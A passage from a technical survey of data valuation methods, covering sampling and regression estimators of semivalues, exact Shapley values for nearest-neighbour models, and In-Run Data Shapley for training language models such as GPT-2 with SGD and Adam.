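*One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu's method for calculating many semivalues from one set of averages, also specifies which subsets to train on. It first computes the averages for the smallest and largest subsets exactly, with 2n + 2 trainings. It then draws each further subset's size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)), which favours small and large subsets over those near half the data. Because this distribution has to serve all semivalues at once, the number of trainings needed for weighted Banzhaf values grows as n^1.5 · log n.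 Choosing the sizes for one particular weighted Banzhaf value reduces this to n log n.

The table states the guarantees in one notation and omits constant factors. The entry for Stratified SVARM follows from its mean squared error by Markov's inequality.

| Method | Semivalue | Trainings for a combined error of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Data Shapley | n² · log(n/δ) / ε² |
| Stratified sampling, equal numbers at each size | Data Shapley | n² · log(n/δ) / ε² |
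| Group testing | Data Shapley | n · log n · log(n/δ) / ε² |
| Stratified SVARM | Data Shapley | n · log n / (ε²δ) |
| One Sample Fits All | Data Shapley, and Beta Shapley with α, β ≥ 1 | n · log(n/δ) / ε² |
| Maximum sample reuse | Data Banzhaf | n · log(n/δ) / ε² |

These rates do not show which method is best on a small budget. In Li and Yu's tests with 24 training examples and 20,000 scores per example, their method was the most accurate of those that can estimate all semivalues. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, tested Li and Yu's method with only 40 scores per player. Its average squared error for the Shapley value was about 22 times that of a method that samples marginal contributions separately at each subset size.

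### Regression-based estimators

Another way to use all the scores is to fit an additive function to them. This function gives each example a number and predicts a subset's score by adding up its members' numbers. The Shapley values are the weighted least-squares fit when the numbers must add up to the utility of the full set. With three examples, the six subsets of one or two examples have equal weights, and the best-fitting numbers are 0.283, 0.283 and 0.133.

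Kernel SHAP, a widely used program for explaining a model's predictions, approximates the solution to this problem from a sample of subsets. Leverage SHAP improves it by sampling subsets with more influence on the fit more often. Both work well when the utility is nearly additive, and they are exact for an additive utility once the sample contains enough different subsets. However, their estimates are biased. The approach has also worked less well for most other semivalues, because the sum of the values is unknown and has to be estimated too.

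Li and Yu connect this to datamodels, regressions that use the list of a model's training examples to predict its output on one test example. With suitable weights on the subsets, the difference between two examples' coefficients equals the difference between their semivalues. One set of training runs can therefore replace a family of such regressions when only the ranking matters.

Witter and colleagues combine regression with sampling. If f is any function fitted to the scores, linearity gives

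φᵢ(u) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(u − f)

The method computes the first term exactly, which is fast if f is additive or built from decision trees, and estimates the second from sampled subsets. To avoid bias, it divides the subsets into ten groups, fits f on nine, uses the tenth to estimate the second term, and averages the results over all ten choices of the held-out group. The estimate stays unbiased even if f is a poor fit, but its sampling error grows with the distance between f and u rather than with the size of the scores.

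Witter and colleagues used 40 scores per player on eight data sets and measured the average squared error relative to the size of the true values. The ratios compare each method's error with that of their tree-based version.

| Method for the Shapley value | Average relative squared error | Ratio to the tree-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Regression adjustment with trees | 0.000135 | 1 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000457 | 3.4 |
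| Regression adjustment with an additive function | 0.000535 | 4.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000876 | 6.5 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 11 |

Because these errors are squared, a ratio of 11 means typical errors are about 3.3 times smaller. Averaged over 12 semivalues, the tree-based version's squared error was 390 times lower than the best earlier method's.

It is uncertain how much of this gain would carry over to training data. The players in these tests were a model's input features, such as a person's age, and each score was an already trained model's prediction with some inputs replaced. On the larger data sets that model was a random forest, which is made of decision trees, so the tests probably favoured a tree-based f. The tree-based version also did worse than Kernel SHAP on very small budgets. For 1,000 training examples, 40 scores per example would require 40,000 trainings, or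 about 11 hours at one second each, and the trees would have to learn how the examples interact from those scores alone.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, use a fitted function of this kind for a version of the Shapley value in which some orders of arrival are more likely than others. They also store every score, so they never have to score the same subset twice. In the three-example game, storing scores reduces the number of trainings across the six orders from 18 to seven. With 1,000 examples it saves little, because random orders almost never repeat a subset other than the full set and the very smallest ones.

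### Sampling error and training noise

All these guarantees concern sampling error, which arises because a method trains on only some of the subsets. Training noise adds a separate error. Suppose an example's true contributions have standard deviation τ across random orders, and each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. After m random orders, the variance of its estimated Data Shapley value is

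(τ² + 2σ²) / m

The 2 appears because each contribution is the difference between two noisy scores. If τ is two percentage points and σ is one, then 1,000 orders give a standard error of 0.077 points, compared with 0.063 without training noise.

Both errors shrink as m grows, so new orders are a better use of the budget than repeated runs on the same subsets. For the same number of trainings, sampling five times as many orders divides both terms by five, while training five times on each subset divides only the noise term.

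One can measure the two errors separately by keeping the subsets fixed and changing the seeds, as in the seed experiments, or by keeping the seeds fixed and changing the subsets. Li and Yu fixed the seed in their tests, which makes each score repeatable and leaves only sampling error, but the scores still depend on the seed they chose.

Jia and Pei study a third source of variation that arises when contributors send a fresh random sample of their data for each request. In their example, hospitals release 500 patient records per request, so a hospital's value changes from one request to the next. They estimate the average and variance of its value over many requests. If the estimate for each request is based on only a few random orders, that variance also includes sampling error, and a hospital's contribution can look less stable than it is.

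### How far retraining can reach

Published experiments roughly show the practical limits. Exact values can be computed for about two dozen examples with a small network. Sampling has reached a few thousand examples with models that train quickly. Ghorbani and Zou valued 3,000 emails using naive Bayes, a simple statistical model, and 1,000 clothing images using a network with one convolutional layer. Wang and Jia used small neural networks on subsets of 2,000 images. In 2026, Jia and Pei still used no more than 1,000 players to test how well their methods scale.

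Repeated retraining is feasible for larger networks if most of the network stays fixed. For several image tasks, Ghorbani and Zou took a network that others had trained on millions of images and retrained only its last layer. Each retraining then takes little compute, but the values measure only what an image adds to that last layer and do not cover the data used to train the rest of the network.

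Larger data sets can be valued if each player is a group of examples. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres that supplied up to 12,838 patients for one disease. With 22 players, 1,000 random orders require 22,000 trainings, or about six hours at one second each. This gives a value for each centre but not for each patient.

The time each training takes determines which estimates are practical. If each training takes an hour, exact values for ten data sources take 1,023 trainings, or 43 days on one machine. The 50,000 trainings in Wang and Jia's seed experiment would take 5.7 years, and sampling 1,000 orderings of 1,000 examples would take 114 years. If each training takes a month, even leave-one-out values for ten sources take 11 months of machine time.

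## Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

A K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier needs almost no training. It stores the training examples and classifies a new case by a vote among the K stored examples closest to it. Scoring every subset of n examples would still take about 2ⁿ steps. But an example can change the vote only if it is among the K nearest members of the coalition it joins, so its effects over all coalitions can be summed with a short formula. Jia and colleagues derive this formula for Data Shapley in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*.

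### From the farthest example inward

For a single test case, let example i be the i-th nearest of the n training examples, and let cᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label for the test case and 0 otherwise. Jia and colleagues define u(S) as the number of correct labels among the K members of S nearest to the test case, divided by K.

The farthest example is among the K nearest only when it joins fewer than K others. It therefore contributes cₙ/K at K of the n coalition sizes and nothing at the rest. If n is at least K, its value is

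φₙ = (1/n) · K · cₙ/K = cₙ/n

Now compare examples i and i+1 by adding each of them to the same coalition S, which contains neither. If K or more members of S are nearer than i, neither example has any effect. Otherwise each would take a place among the K nearest and push out the same member, if any, so the two scores differ by (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K. The difference between their values is this amount times the chance that S contains fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer examples. Under Data Shapley's weights, S is equally likely to contain 0, 1, 2 or any other number of them up to i − 1, so the chance is min(K, i)/i. This gives the recursion

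φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/K · min(K, i)/i

Suppose K = 1 and there are three examples, labelled correct, wrong and correct in order of distance. Then

- φ₃ = 1/3
- φ₂ = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6
- φ₁ = −1/6 + 1 = 5/6

The values sum to 1, which is the utility of the full set. The second example has a negative value because of one coalition, which contains only the third example. Adding the second example to that coalition changes the prediction from right to wrong.

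The recursion also reproduces the values in the game with A, B and C. Suppose a model answers each of the ten questions with the label of the nearest example, but gives no answer if that example is too far away, so an example out of reach counts as wrong. If the examples within reach of each question are the ones that led to the right answer before, the recursion splits the credit for each question in the same way, and the averages are again 0.283, 0.283 and 0.133.

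Other semivalues change only the starting value and the chance that fewer than K nearer examples are present. With K = 5 and i = 21, this chance is 24% for Data Shapley but 0.6% for Data Banzhaf, so Data Banzhaf hardly distinguishes between examples beyond the first twenty or so. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows that leave-one-out gives every example outside the K nearest a value of exactly zero.

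### Sorting as the main cost

Sorting the examples by distance takes on the order of n log n steps, and the recursion then needs a single pass. By linearity, the values for a whole test set are the averages of the values for its test cases. With K = 1, Jia and colleagues measured these times per test case:

| Data set | Training examples | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 11.3 |
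| Yahoo Flickr photos | 10 million | 203 |

At these rates, valuing CIFAR-10 against 10,000 test images takes a little over two hours. Jia and colleagues also offer a faster approximation, which uses hashing to find the nearest examples without sorting the rest. It took 44 seconds on the Flickr photos, but they allowed an error of 0.1 per value, so for each test case, all but the nine nearest examples get a value of zero.

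The speed depends on each player being a single example. When M contributors each supply several examples, the exact calculation takes on the order of Mᴷ steps, or M log M when K = 1.

### Coalitions smaller than K

The original utility always divides by K, even when a coalition has fewer than K members. With K = 5, a single correct example therefore scores 0.2, although a model with only that example would assign probability 1 to the correct label. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) instead divides by the actual number of voters and sets the empty coalition's utility to the accuracy of a random guess.

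When K = 2 in the example with labels correct, wrong and correct, the wrong example has a value of −1/6 under the original utility, because it lowers the score only when it joins both of the others. Under the corrected utility with two classes, its value is −1/2, because it lowers the score by 1/2 whichever coalition it joins.

The corrected recursion takes the same time as the original. When adjacent examples in the order have different labels, it widens the gap between their values by (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)/(n − 1). With K = 5 and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.0013, which is negligible compared with the gap of 0.2 among the five nearest examples but larger than the gap of 0.001 among the farthest. Wang and Jia found that the correction improved detection of mislabelled examples on most of their data sets.

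### Weighted votes and distance thresholds

Many KNN models give nearer neighbours more weight. The predicted probability of the correct label is then that label's share of the total weight of the K neighbours. This total varies between coalitions, so very few marginal contributions are equal and the shortcut above fails. Jia and colleagues had to enumerate all possible sets of neighbours, which takes on the order of nᴷ steps.

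*Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) avoids the problem by changing the utility. It scores each prediction as right or wrong, so an example's contribution to a coalition can only be 1, 0 or −1, and it rounds the weights to W levels. The value then depends on how many coalitions of each size switch from a wrong prediction to a right one, or the reverse, when the example is added. The algorithm counts these coalitions by building up the possible vote totals one example at a time, in about WK²n² steps. An approximation that ignores all but the √n nearest examples takes on the order of n^1.5 steps and never changes the sign of a value or overstates its size.

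To test the values, Wang, Mittal and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 data sets. They measured the chance that a mislabelled example gets a lower value than a correctly labelled one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With K = 5, the weighted values scored higher than Jia and colleagues' unweighted ones on all 13 data sets, averaging 0.86 against 0.77. Right-or-wrong scoring without weights averaged 0.76, so the improvement came from the weights. But on images of dogs and fish, Jia and colleagues had found that weighted and unweighted values were nearly the same. They attributed this to the images having thousands of features, which makes the nearest neighbours all about equally far away.

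*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lets every training example within a fixed distance of the test case vote, instead of a fixed number of neighbours, so whether an example votes does not depend on which others are present. Its value can be calculated from its own label and distance and three counts: the other examples, those within the fixed distance, and those within that distance that have the correct label. Calculating all n values takes time proportional to n, and in practice the method was about 30% faster than the original on large datasets.

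They were designed mainly to protect privacy. A contributor's value depends on other people's records, so it can reveal whether a particular record is in the data set. An attack on the original values detected this well above chance in some settings but barely above chance in others. Adding random noise to the three counts protects the other contributors, and the noisy values could still be used to find most of the flipped labels.

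### Regression with weighted neighbours

In regression, the model predicts the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, and the utility is the negative squared error. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, compute exact values for this model without changing the utility. They observe that the Shapley value can be computed from sums of utilities, without counting the coalitions that share each contribution. Coalitions whose K nearest members have the same total weight also have the same denominator in the weighted average, so their utilities are easy to add up.

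In their illustration, K = 2 and four examples have weights 2, 1, 1 and 2 and target values 6, 3, 8 and 4. The correct answer for the test case is 5. Subtracting 5 from each target value and multiplying by the example's weight gives weighted errors of 2, −2, 3 and −2. Four of the six pairs have a total weight of 3. Adding the weighted errors within each of these pairs gives 0, 5, −4 and 1, so the pairs' utilities add up to −(0 + 25 + 16 + 1)/9 = −4.67. To update this sum when another example joins every pair, the algorithm needs to store only the number of pairs, the sum of their weighted errors and the sum of the squares of those errors.

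The algorithm builds these sums once for all the examples, then subtracts the coalitions that contain i to get the value of i. Only two sets of coefficients depend on the size weights, so changing those coefficients gives any other semivalue. The same approach also speeds up the exact calculation for right-or-wrong classification by a factor of n.

| Model | Steps for all n values and one test case |
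|---|---|
| Unweighted | n log n |
| Distance threshold | n |
| Weighted, right-or-wrong score (Wang, Mittal and Jia) | WK²n² |
| Weighted, right-or-wrong score (Lyu and Peng) | WK²n after sorting |
| Weighted regression (Jia and colleagues) | nᴷ |
| Weighted regression (Lyu and Peng) | WK²n after sorting |

With K = 5 and eight weight levels, 100,000 synthetic examples took 8.5 seconds per test case. Rounding the weights to eight levels changes the ranking slightly, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.962 between the rankings before and after. For unrounded weights, Lyu and Peng replace the division by the squared total weight A² with an integral:

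1/A² = ∫₀^∞ t·e^(−tA) dt

For each fixed t, e^(−tA) is a product with one factor per neighbour, so the algorithm does not need to group coalitions by weight. It approximates the integral using a fixed set of points, with a proven limit on the numerical error. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the error also stayed within the limit in all 72,000 test runs on a computer. The method does not extend from squared error to absolute error, for which exact values are #P-hard to compute even without weights.

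Lyu and Peng then ran permutation sampling for the same computing time on real data sets. With ten test cases, the Kendall correlation between its ranking and the exact one fell from 0.93 for 150 training examples to 0.34 for 100,000. But sampling was just as good at finding examples with deliberately altered targets.

### Local Shapley

In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of neighbours to other models. For each test case t, they choose a support set N(t) of training examples that can affect the prediction. In a decision tree, these are the examples that reach the same part of the tree as t. They then replace u(S) with the utility of the members of S that are in N(t). All other examples become null players with a value of zero, so the method only has to train on subsets of N(t). It also trains on each subset only once, even if the support sets of many test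 cases contain it.

The local values equal the original ones if examples outside the support set never affect the utility. This is true for the threshold model but not for ordinary KNN, because a distant example becomes a neighbour when the nearer ones are missing. In the K = 1 example, if the support set contains only the two nearest examples, the third-nearest becomes the neighbour when both are missing, and the local values ignore its effect on the utility.

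| | Example 1 (correct) | Example 2 (wrong) | Example 3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Local Shapley | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong example no longer has a negative value, because it did harm only by displacing example 3. For unweighted KNN, the recursion implies that restricting the game to the nearest examples shifts all their values by the same amount, so their ranking for one test case is unchanged. But the shift differs between test cases, so averaging over test cases can change the ranking.

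Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. If adding each outside example changes i's contribution to any coalition by at most some amount, the error in i's value is at most half the sum of these amounts, because each outside example comes before i in half of all random orders. In the example above, the bound is 1/2 and the actual error is 1/6. With thousands of outside examples, even tiny effects can add up to more than a typical value, so the bound guarantees little unless the effects shrink quickly.

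In experiments, the correlation between local and full Data Shapley values ranged from 0.516 to 0.839 across four kinds of model. It was highest for weighted KNN and lower for graph neural networks, in which all the training examples affect shared parameters. For weighted KNN on handwritten digits, the correlation rose from 0.443 with one example in the support set to 0.839 with ten and 0.901 with twenty. Both sets of values were sampling estimates, so some of the disagreement may be noise. With ten examples in the support set, the method needed 0.9 million trainings instead of 1.1 billion.

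### Nearest neighbours in place of a neural network

People often use KNN values for data that will train a neural network. They run each example through a network, use the outputs of one of its last layers as features, and calculate exact values for a KNN model on those features. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* describes this as using a faster surrogate for the utility function u. The values are exact for the KNN model's utility function, which differs from that of the neural network being trained.

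Exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbour models measure how much an example's label helps to classify test cases with similar features. They leave out whatever the example would contribute to learning the features. For instance, a photograph gets no credit for helping a network learn to recognise fur.

The data used to train the feature extractor also matters. Jia and colleagues suggest taking features from the network whose training data is being valued and choosing K so that the KNN model is about as accurate as that network. Wu and colleagues instead require a network trained on other data, so that u(S) depends only on the examples in S. Otherwise, each example has already influenced the features, and leaving it out of a coalition does not remove that influence.

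One argument for substituting KNN for another model is its accuracy. On features from a neural network, Jia and colleagues found that KNN with K = 5 classified 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 87% for logistic regression. On ImageNet the figures were 84% and 82%. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) likewise justifies KNN as a proxy by its comparable performance. But similar accuracy on the full data set is weak evidence that two models give individual points similar values, because those values depend on how the score changes over all the smaller coalitions.

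Comparing the values themselves gives more direct evidence. Jia and colleagues plotted KNN values against logistic regression values for Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, and described the two as correlated, but gave no coefficient. They also noted that KNN values do not distinguish between neighbouring examples with the same label. In a related test, Yang and colleagues used a different model to choose the support sets for a KNN model. Agreement with the full values fell moderately when they used a decision tree and further when they used a support vector machine, so which examples matter for a prediction depends partly on the model.

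For neural networks, Wu and colleagues compared how useful the values were, not the values themselves. They found mislabelled clothing images faster with KNN values than with truncated Monte Carlo estimates of the network's Data Shapley values. When they removed low-valued census records and retrained a small network, the network's own values did slightly better. Changing the network that supplied the features made little difference. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found KNN values much better than retraining-based Data Shapley estimates at detecting wrong labels, which they attributed to noise in those estimates.

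These results support using KNN values to find label errors, but not to pay contributors, because payment also depends on how the correctly labelled examples rank. Noise also makes it hard to compare KNN values directly with a network's Data Shapley values. When two estimates of the same network's values barely correlate, as in Wang and Jia's seed experiment, a low correlation with KNN values could come from noise in the estimates rather than the choice of model.

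## Avoiding retraining for large neural networks

KNN values avoid retraining by replacing the network with a simpler model. Other methods keep the network and measure each example's effect during training. A neural network learns through many small updates to its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. For each update, the training algorithm computes the loss, a measure of the model's error, on a few training examples, called a batch. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate sets the size of this step.

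### Gradient Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's 2019 paper already included a method that avoids retraining, called gradient Shapley. It works like permutation sampling, except that it updates the same model once for each example in the random order instead of training a new model each time an example is added. An example's credit is the change in the score after its update. Each order therefore takes a single pass through the data.

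Gradient Shapley uses a model updated once on each of 50 examples to approximate a model fully trained on those 50. Most networks need several passes through the data, so Ghorbani and Zou looked for the learning rate that works best in a single pass, which was larger than usual. The method still needs many such passes and a new score after every update, which is too expensive for a language model that its developers can afford to train only once.

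### A small game at every update

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) describe In-Run Data Shapley, which computes values during the training run that produces the model. They presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

At update t, the model has parameters w and the players are the examples in the current batch. The utility of a subset S is the reduction in validation loss, meaning the loss on held-out data, if the update used only the examples in S:

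uₜ(S) = L(w) − L(w − η · Σ gⱼ), with j running over S

Here L is the validation loss, η is the learning rate and gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on example j. The paper's formulas have the opposite sign because they measure the change in loss rather than the reduction. The learning rate is the same for every subset, so a smaller subset usually produces a shorter step.

Each example in the batch gets its Data Shapley value in this small game, and every example outside the batch gets zero. Because the Shapley value is linear, each example's total is the sum of its values over all updates. By the efficiency property, the totals for all examples sum to the reduction in validation loss over the whole run.

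A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, so calculating exact values at every update would still take too much computation. But one update changes the parameters very little, so a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point with a simple polynomial, describes the change in loss well.

### First- and second-order values

The first-order approximation treats the validation loss as a straight line over the length of one step. Let v be the gradient of the validation loss. Then

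uₜ(S) ≈ η · Σ v·gⱼ

and the value of example i at this update is η · v·gᵢ. The dot product v·gᵢ is positive if the step that lowers the loss on example i also lowers the validation loss, and negative if it raises it.

The second-order approximation adds the curvature of the validation loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives H. This subtracts (η²/2)·gⱼᵀHgₖ for every ordered pair of examples j and k in S, including each example paired with itself. When i joins a coalition that contains j, the pair appears twice in the sum, as (i, j) and (j, i), and lowers the utility by η²·gᵢᵀHgⱼ. In a random order, j is ahead of i half the time, so i bears half of this amount. The value of i is therefore

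η · v·gᵢ − (η²/2) · Σ gᵢᵀHgⱼ, with j running over the whole batch

If the batch contains a copy of i, the second term usually lowers the value of both. Wang and colleagues describe this as distributing the value among similar examples. However, the values drop only if the curvature is positive in the direction of the gradient and the copies are in the same batch. Two copies are rarely in the same batch when each batch has 16 examples and the training set has hundreds of thousands.

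Wang and colleagues point out that the first-order value equals the ideal version of TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020. Pruthi and colleagues considered that version infeasible to compute, so they used a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and only the last layer's parameters.

### When the choice of semivalue stops mattering

The first-order utility is additive, and in an additive game every semivalue assigns each example exactly the amount that example adds. Data Shapley, Data Banzhaf, Beta Shapley and leave-one-out therefore all give the same first-order values. Wang and colleagues justify their method by the Shapley value's uniqueness, but the axioms that distinguish it from other semivalues make no difference at first order, where the results depend on how one defines the game.

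With pairwise interactions, the semivalues can differ, but only through one number. Let aᵢ be the utility of i alone and bᵢⱼ the extra utility, positive or negative, when i and j are together. If larger groups have no further interactions, every semivalue has the form

φᵢ = aᵢ + q · Σ bᵢⱼ

where q is the probability that another given example is in the coalition that i joins. For Data Shapley q is one half, because j comes before i in half of all orders. For Data Banzhaf it is also one half, because each example joins on the toss of a fair coin. The two therefore agree. For leave-one-out q is 1, and for Beta(4,1) it is one fifth.

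The agreement does not hold in the three-example game. A and B together score 0.6 less than the sum of their separate scores, and C paired with either of them scores 0.1 less than the sum. With only these pairwise interactions, the full set would have a utility of 0.6. Its actual utility is 0.7, so there is also a three-way interaction of 0.1. Each cell gives the value of A, which is the same as B's, and then the value of C.

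| Effects included | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| Single examples and pairs | 0.25, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.1 | −0.1, 0 |
| All | 0.283, 0.133 | 0.275, 0.125 | 0, 0.1 |

Data Shapley gives each example in a three-way interaction a third of that interaction, and Data Banzhaf gives each a quarter. In a single training update, interactions among three or more examples are of order η³, so the two values should be almost identical when the learning rate η is small.

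### Dot products without stored gradients

The formulas need a separate gradient for every example, but ordinary training computes only their sum over the batch. Computing the gradients one at a time is slow, and storing each one takes as much memory as the model's parameters.

Wang and colleagues avoid both with what they call the ghost dot-product. In a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, an example's gradient is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's input a and the error signal e that training sends back to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

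(aᵢ·aⱼ) · (eᵢ·eⱼ)

For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the shortcut takes 3,840 multiplications instead of about 2.4 million. Text is more complicated because every token, a word or part of a word, has its own pair of vectors. The shortcut then requires two tables of comparisons between every token of one text and every token of the other, so forming the gradients directly can take less memory for long texts and small layers.

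Training already computes the vectors a and e for each example in the batch. Adding the validation example to the same pass gives its vectors too, and the algorithm excludes that example from the parameter update. Second-order values require one more backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients.

Wang and colleagues measured the speed of training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on one A100 processor:

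| Method | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

Computing first-order values slows training by about 7%, and computing second-order values slightly more than doubles the training time. The ghost method is 17 to 19 times faster than computing separate gradients, although the paper's text gives the speedup as more than 30 times.

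One test of the Taylor approximation compared its first-order values with Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders, for a single update of GPT-2 with a batch of 16. The root-mean-square error was about 0.0003. This supports the approximation for a single update, but it does not show whether adding up an example's values across updates predicts the effect of retraining without that example.

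### Findings on GPT-2 and the Pile

Most of the experiments trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a public collection of text, with the copyrighted parts left out. In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on a random subset of about 10 billion tokens and valued each text by its effect on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. Some were noisy or badly formatted, and others may simply have differed from the validation data. After removing every text with a negative value and training again, they reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer updates. Influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out values from the final model, gave a slightly smaller improvement. This reduction applies only to the second run, since the first has to finish to identify which texts to remove.

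In-run values also show when during training an example helps. For a validation text about mathematics, arXiv papers had by far the largest share of the total value over the first 10,000 updates. General web pages helped during the first few updates, then had negative values that rose towards zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns the basics of language from general text early on, and that this text matters less later.

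In a third experiment, GPT-4 rewrote a training text, and the new version served as the validation text. The table shows the average rank of the original among about 320,000 training texts. In the last column, texts are ranked by the words they share with the new version.

| New version | First-order | Second-order | Influence functions | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
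| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic only | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that some owners should receive royalties even when a model's output doesn't closely resemble their work. The ranks support part of this argument, because a text can rank in the top 0.05% for an output that shares only its topic. But a rank doesn't measure the size of the contribution, which a payment would depend on. For heavy paraphrases, counting shared words found the original more reliably than any of the gradient methods.

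### How in-run values differ from retraining values

A retraining-based value averages over many models trained on different subsets, while an in-run value applies to one model. Wang and colleagues regard this focus as an advantage for explaining or debugging a model that a company deploys. In-run values also remove the need to decide whether a small subset should have the same learning rate and batch size as the full data. To judge data quality in general, Wang and colleagues recommend values that do not depend on one run's random choices.

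An in-run value depends on the order of the data. Suppose a run uses A, then C, then B, one example per batch, and each update brings the model to the score listed in the three-example game. A gets 0.6, C gets 0.1 and B gets 0, the same credits that permutation sampling would compute for that one order. A and B are identical records, but their values are very different because A came first. A run that started with B would swap their values, while Data Shapley gives each copy 0.283. In-run values have no sampling noise for a given run, since repeating it exactly produces the same values, but different runs can give different values.

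An example also gets credit only for the updates in which it appears. Wang and colleagues describe the sum of the one-step utilities as the total change in loss when only a subset S is used. This differs from training on S, because every one-step game starts from the parameters that the full data produced. If an early text teaches the model grammar and so makes later texts more useful, the later texts get all the credit for the later gains. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) accounts for training order and defines a leave-one-out value for a particular training run.

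The validation data must also exist before training starts, because the method compares gradients during the run. If new validation data arrive later, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the values from saved checkpoints.

### Models trained with Adam

The formulas above assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which an update is a sum of the examples' gradients. Most language models are trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first update, this division cancels the size of the gradient, so two examples that push a parameter in the same direction move it no further together than either would alone. Their effects therefore do not add up. Wang and colleagues used the SGD formula as an approximation for Adam and reported that it worked well in practice.

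*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for Adam itself. It treats the running averages from earlier updates as fixed and uses another Taylor expansion to approximate how the current gradient affects the division. This restores additivity, so the choice of semivalue again makes no difference. With this method, GPT-2 Small trained at 95% of normal speed and needed almost no extra memory. However, because the averages are treated as fixed, an example gets no credit for its gradient's effect on later updates, which carry nine-tenths of the gradient's weight with Adam's usual settings.

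How badly the SGD formula fits Adam depends on the comparison. Ding and colleagues directly measured the effects of single updates within one Adam run. The SGD scores correlated with these effects at 0.84 (0.74 in the paper's introduction), and the Adam scores at above 0.99. The abstract instead gives 0.11 for SGD, which seems to come from comparing separate SGD and Adam runs. That figure would then reflect all the other differences between the two runs as well as the choice of formula.

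They also estimated retraining-based Data Shapley values under both optimizers and found a correlation of only 0.058 between the two sets. They conclude that an example's value depends fundamentally on the optimizer. That may be true, but such estimates can differ just as much under a single optimizer, as they did in Wang and Jia's seed experiment.

Two further tests looked at practical uses. The first trained DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, on a small set of Wikipedia text and searched for the source of a paraphrase among about 1,000 texts. The source's average rank was 6.6 with the Adam scores and 150 with the SGD scores. The SGD result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, where the SGD formula ranked the source first among 320,000, so the smaller model and data set may also have contributed to the poor ranking.

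The second test used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, fine-tuned (trained further) on 5,000 sentences from film reviews. Removing the lowest-valued 10% and retraining gave an accuracy of 88.8%, against 87.0% after random removal. The gain was under one point when 20% or 30% was removed. With SGD for both scoring and retraining, the gains over random removal were larger, at 2.6 to 5.2 points, but overall accuracy was lower. The test never used SGD scores to choose data for an Adam-trained model, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong formula would do.

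### Preference-tuned language models

Developers often tune a language model on human preferences after its main training. Each record contains a prompt, a response that people or another model preferred, and one they rejected. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Mélissa Tamine and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) values whole sources of these records. Calculating exact Shapley values for n sources normally requires 2ⁿ − 1 tuning runs, but the proposed method requires only n, one for each source.

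It applies to a family of tuning methods that includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Their loss depends only on how far tuning changes the odds between two responses, relative to the model it started from. If tuning reaches the exact optimum, a source multiplies those odds by the same factor whatever the starting model. Tuning on several sources one after another therefore multiplies their factors, and the order doesn't matter. In logarithms, the score of response y for a coalition S is

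log π₀(y) + Σ [log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y)], with i running over S

where π₀ is the original model's probability for the response and πᵢ is its probability after tuning on source i alone. The result equals the coalition model's log-probability up to a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, so it ranks responses correctly.

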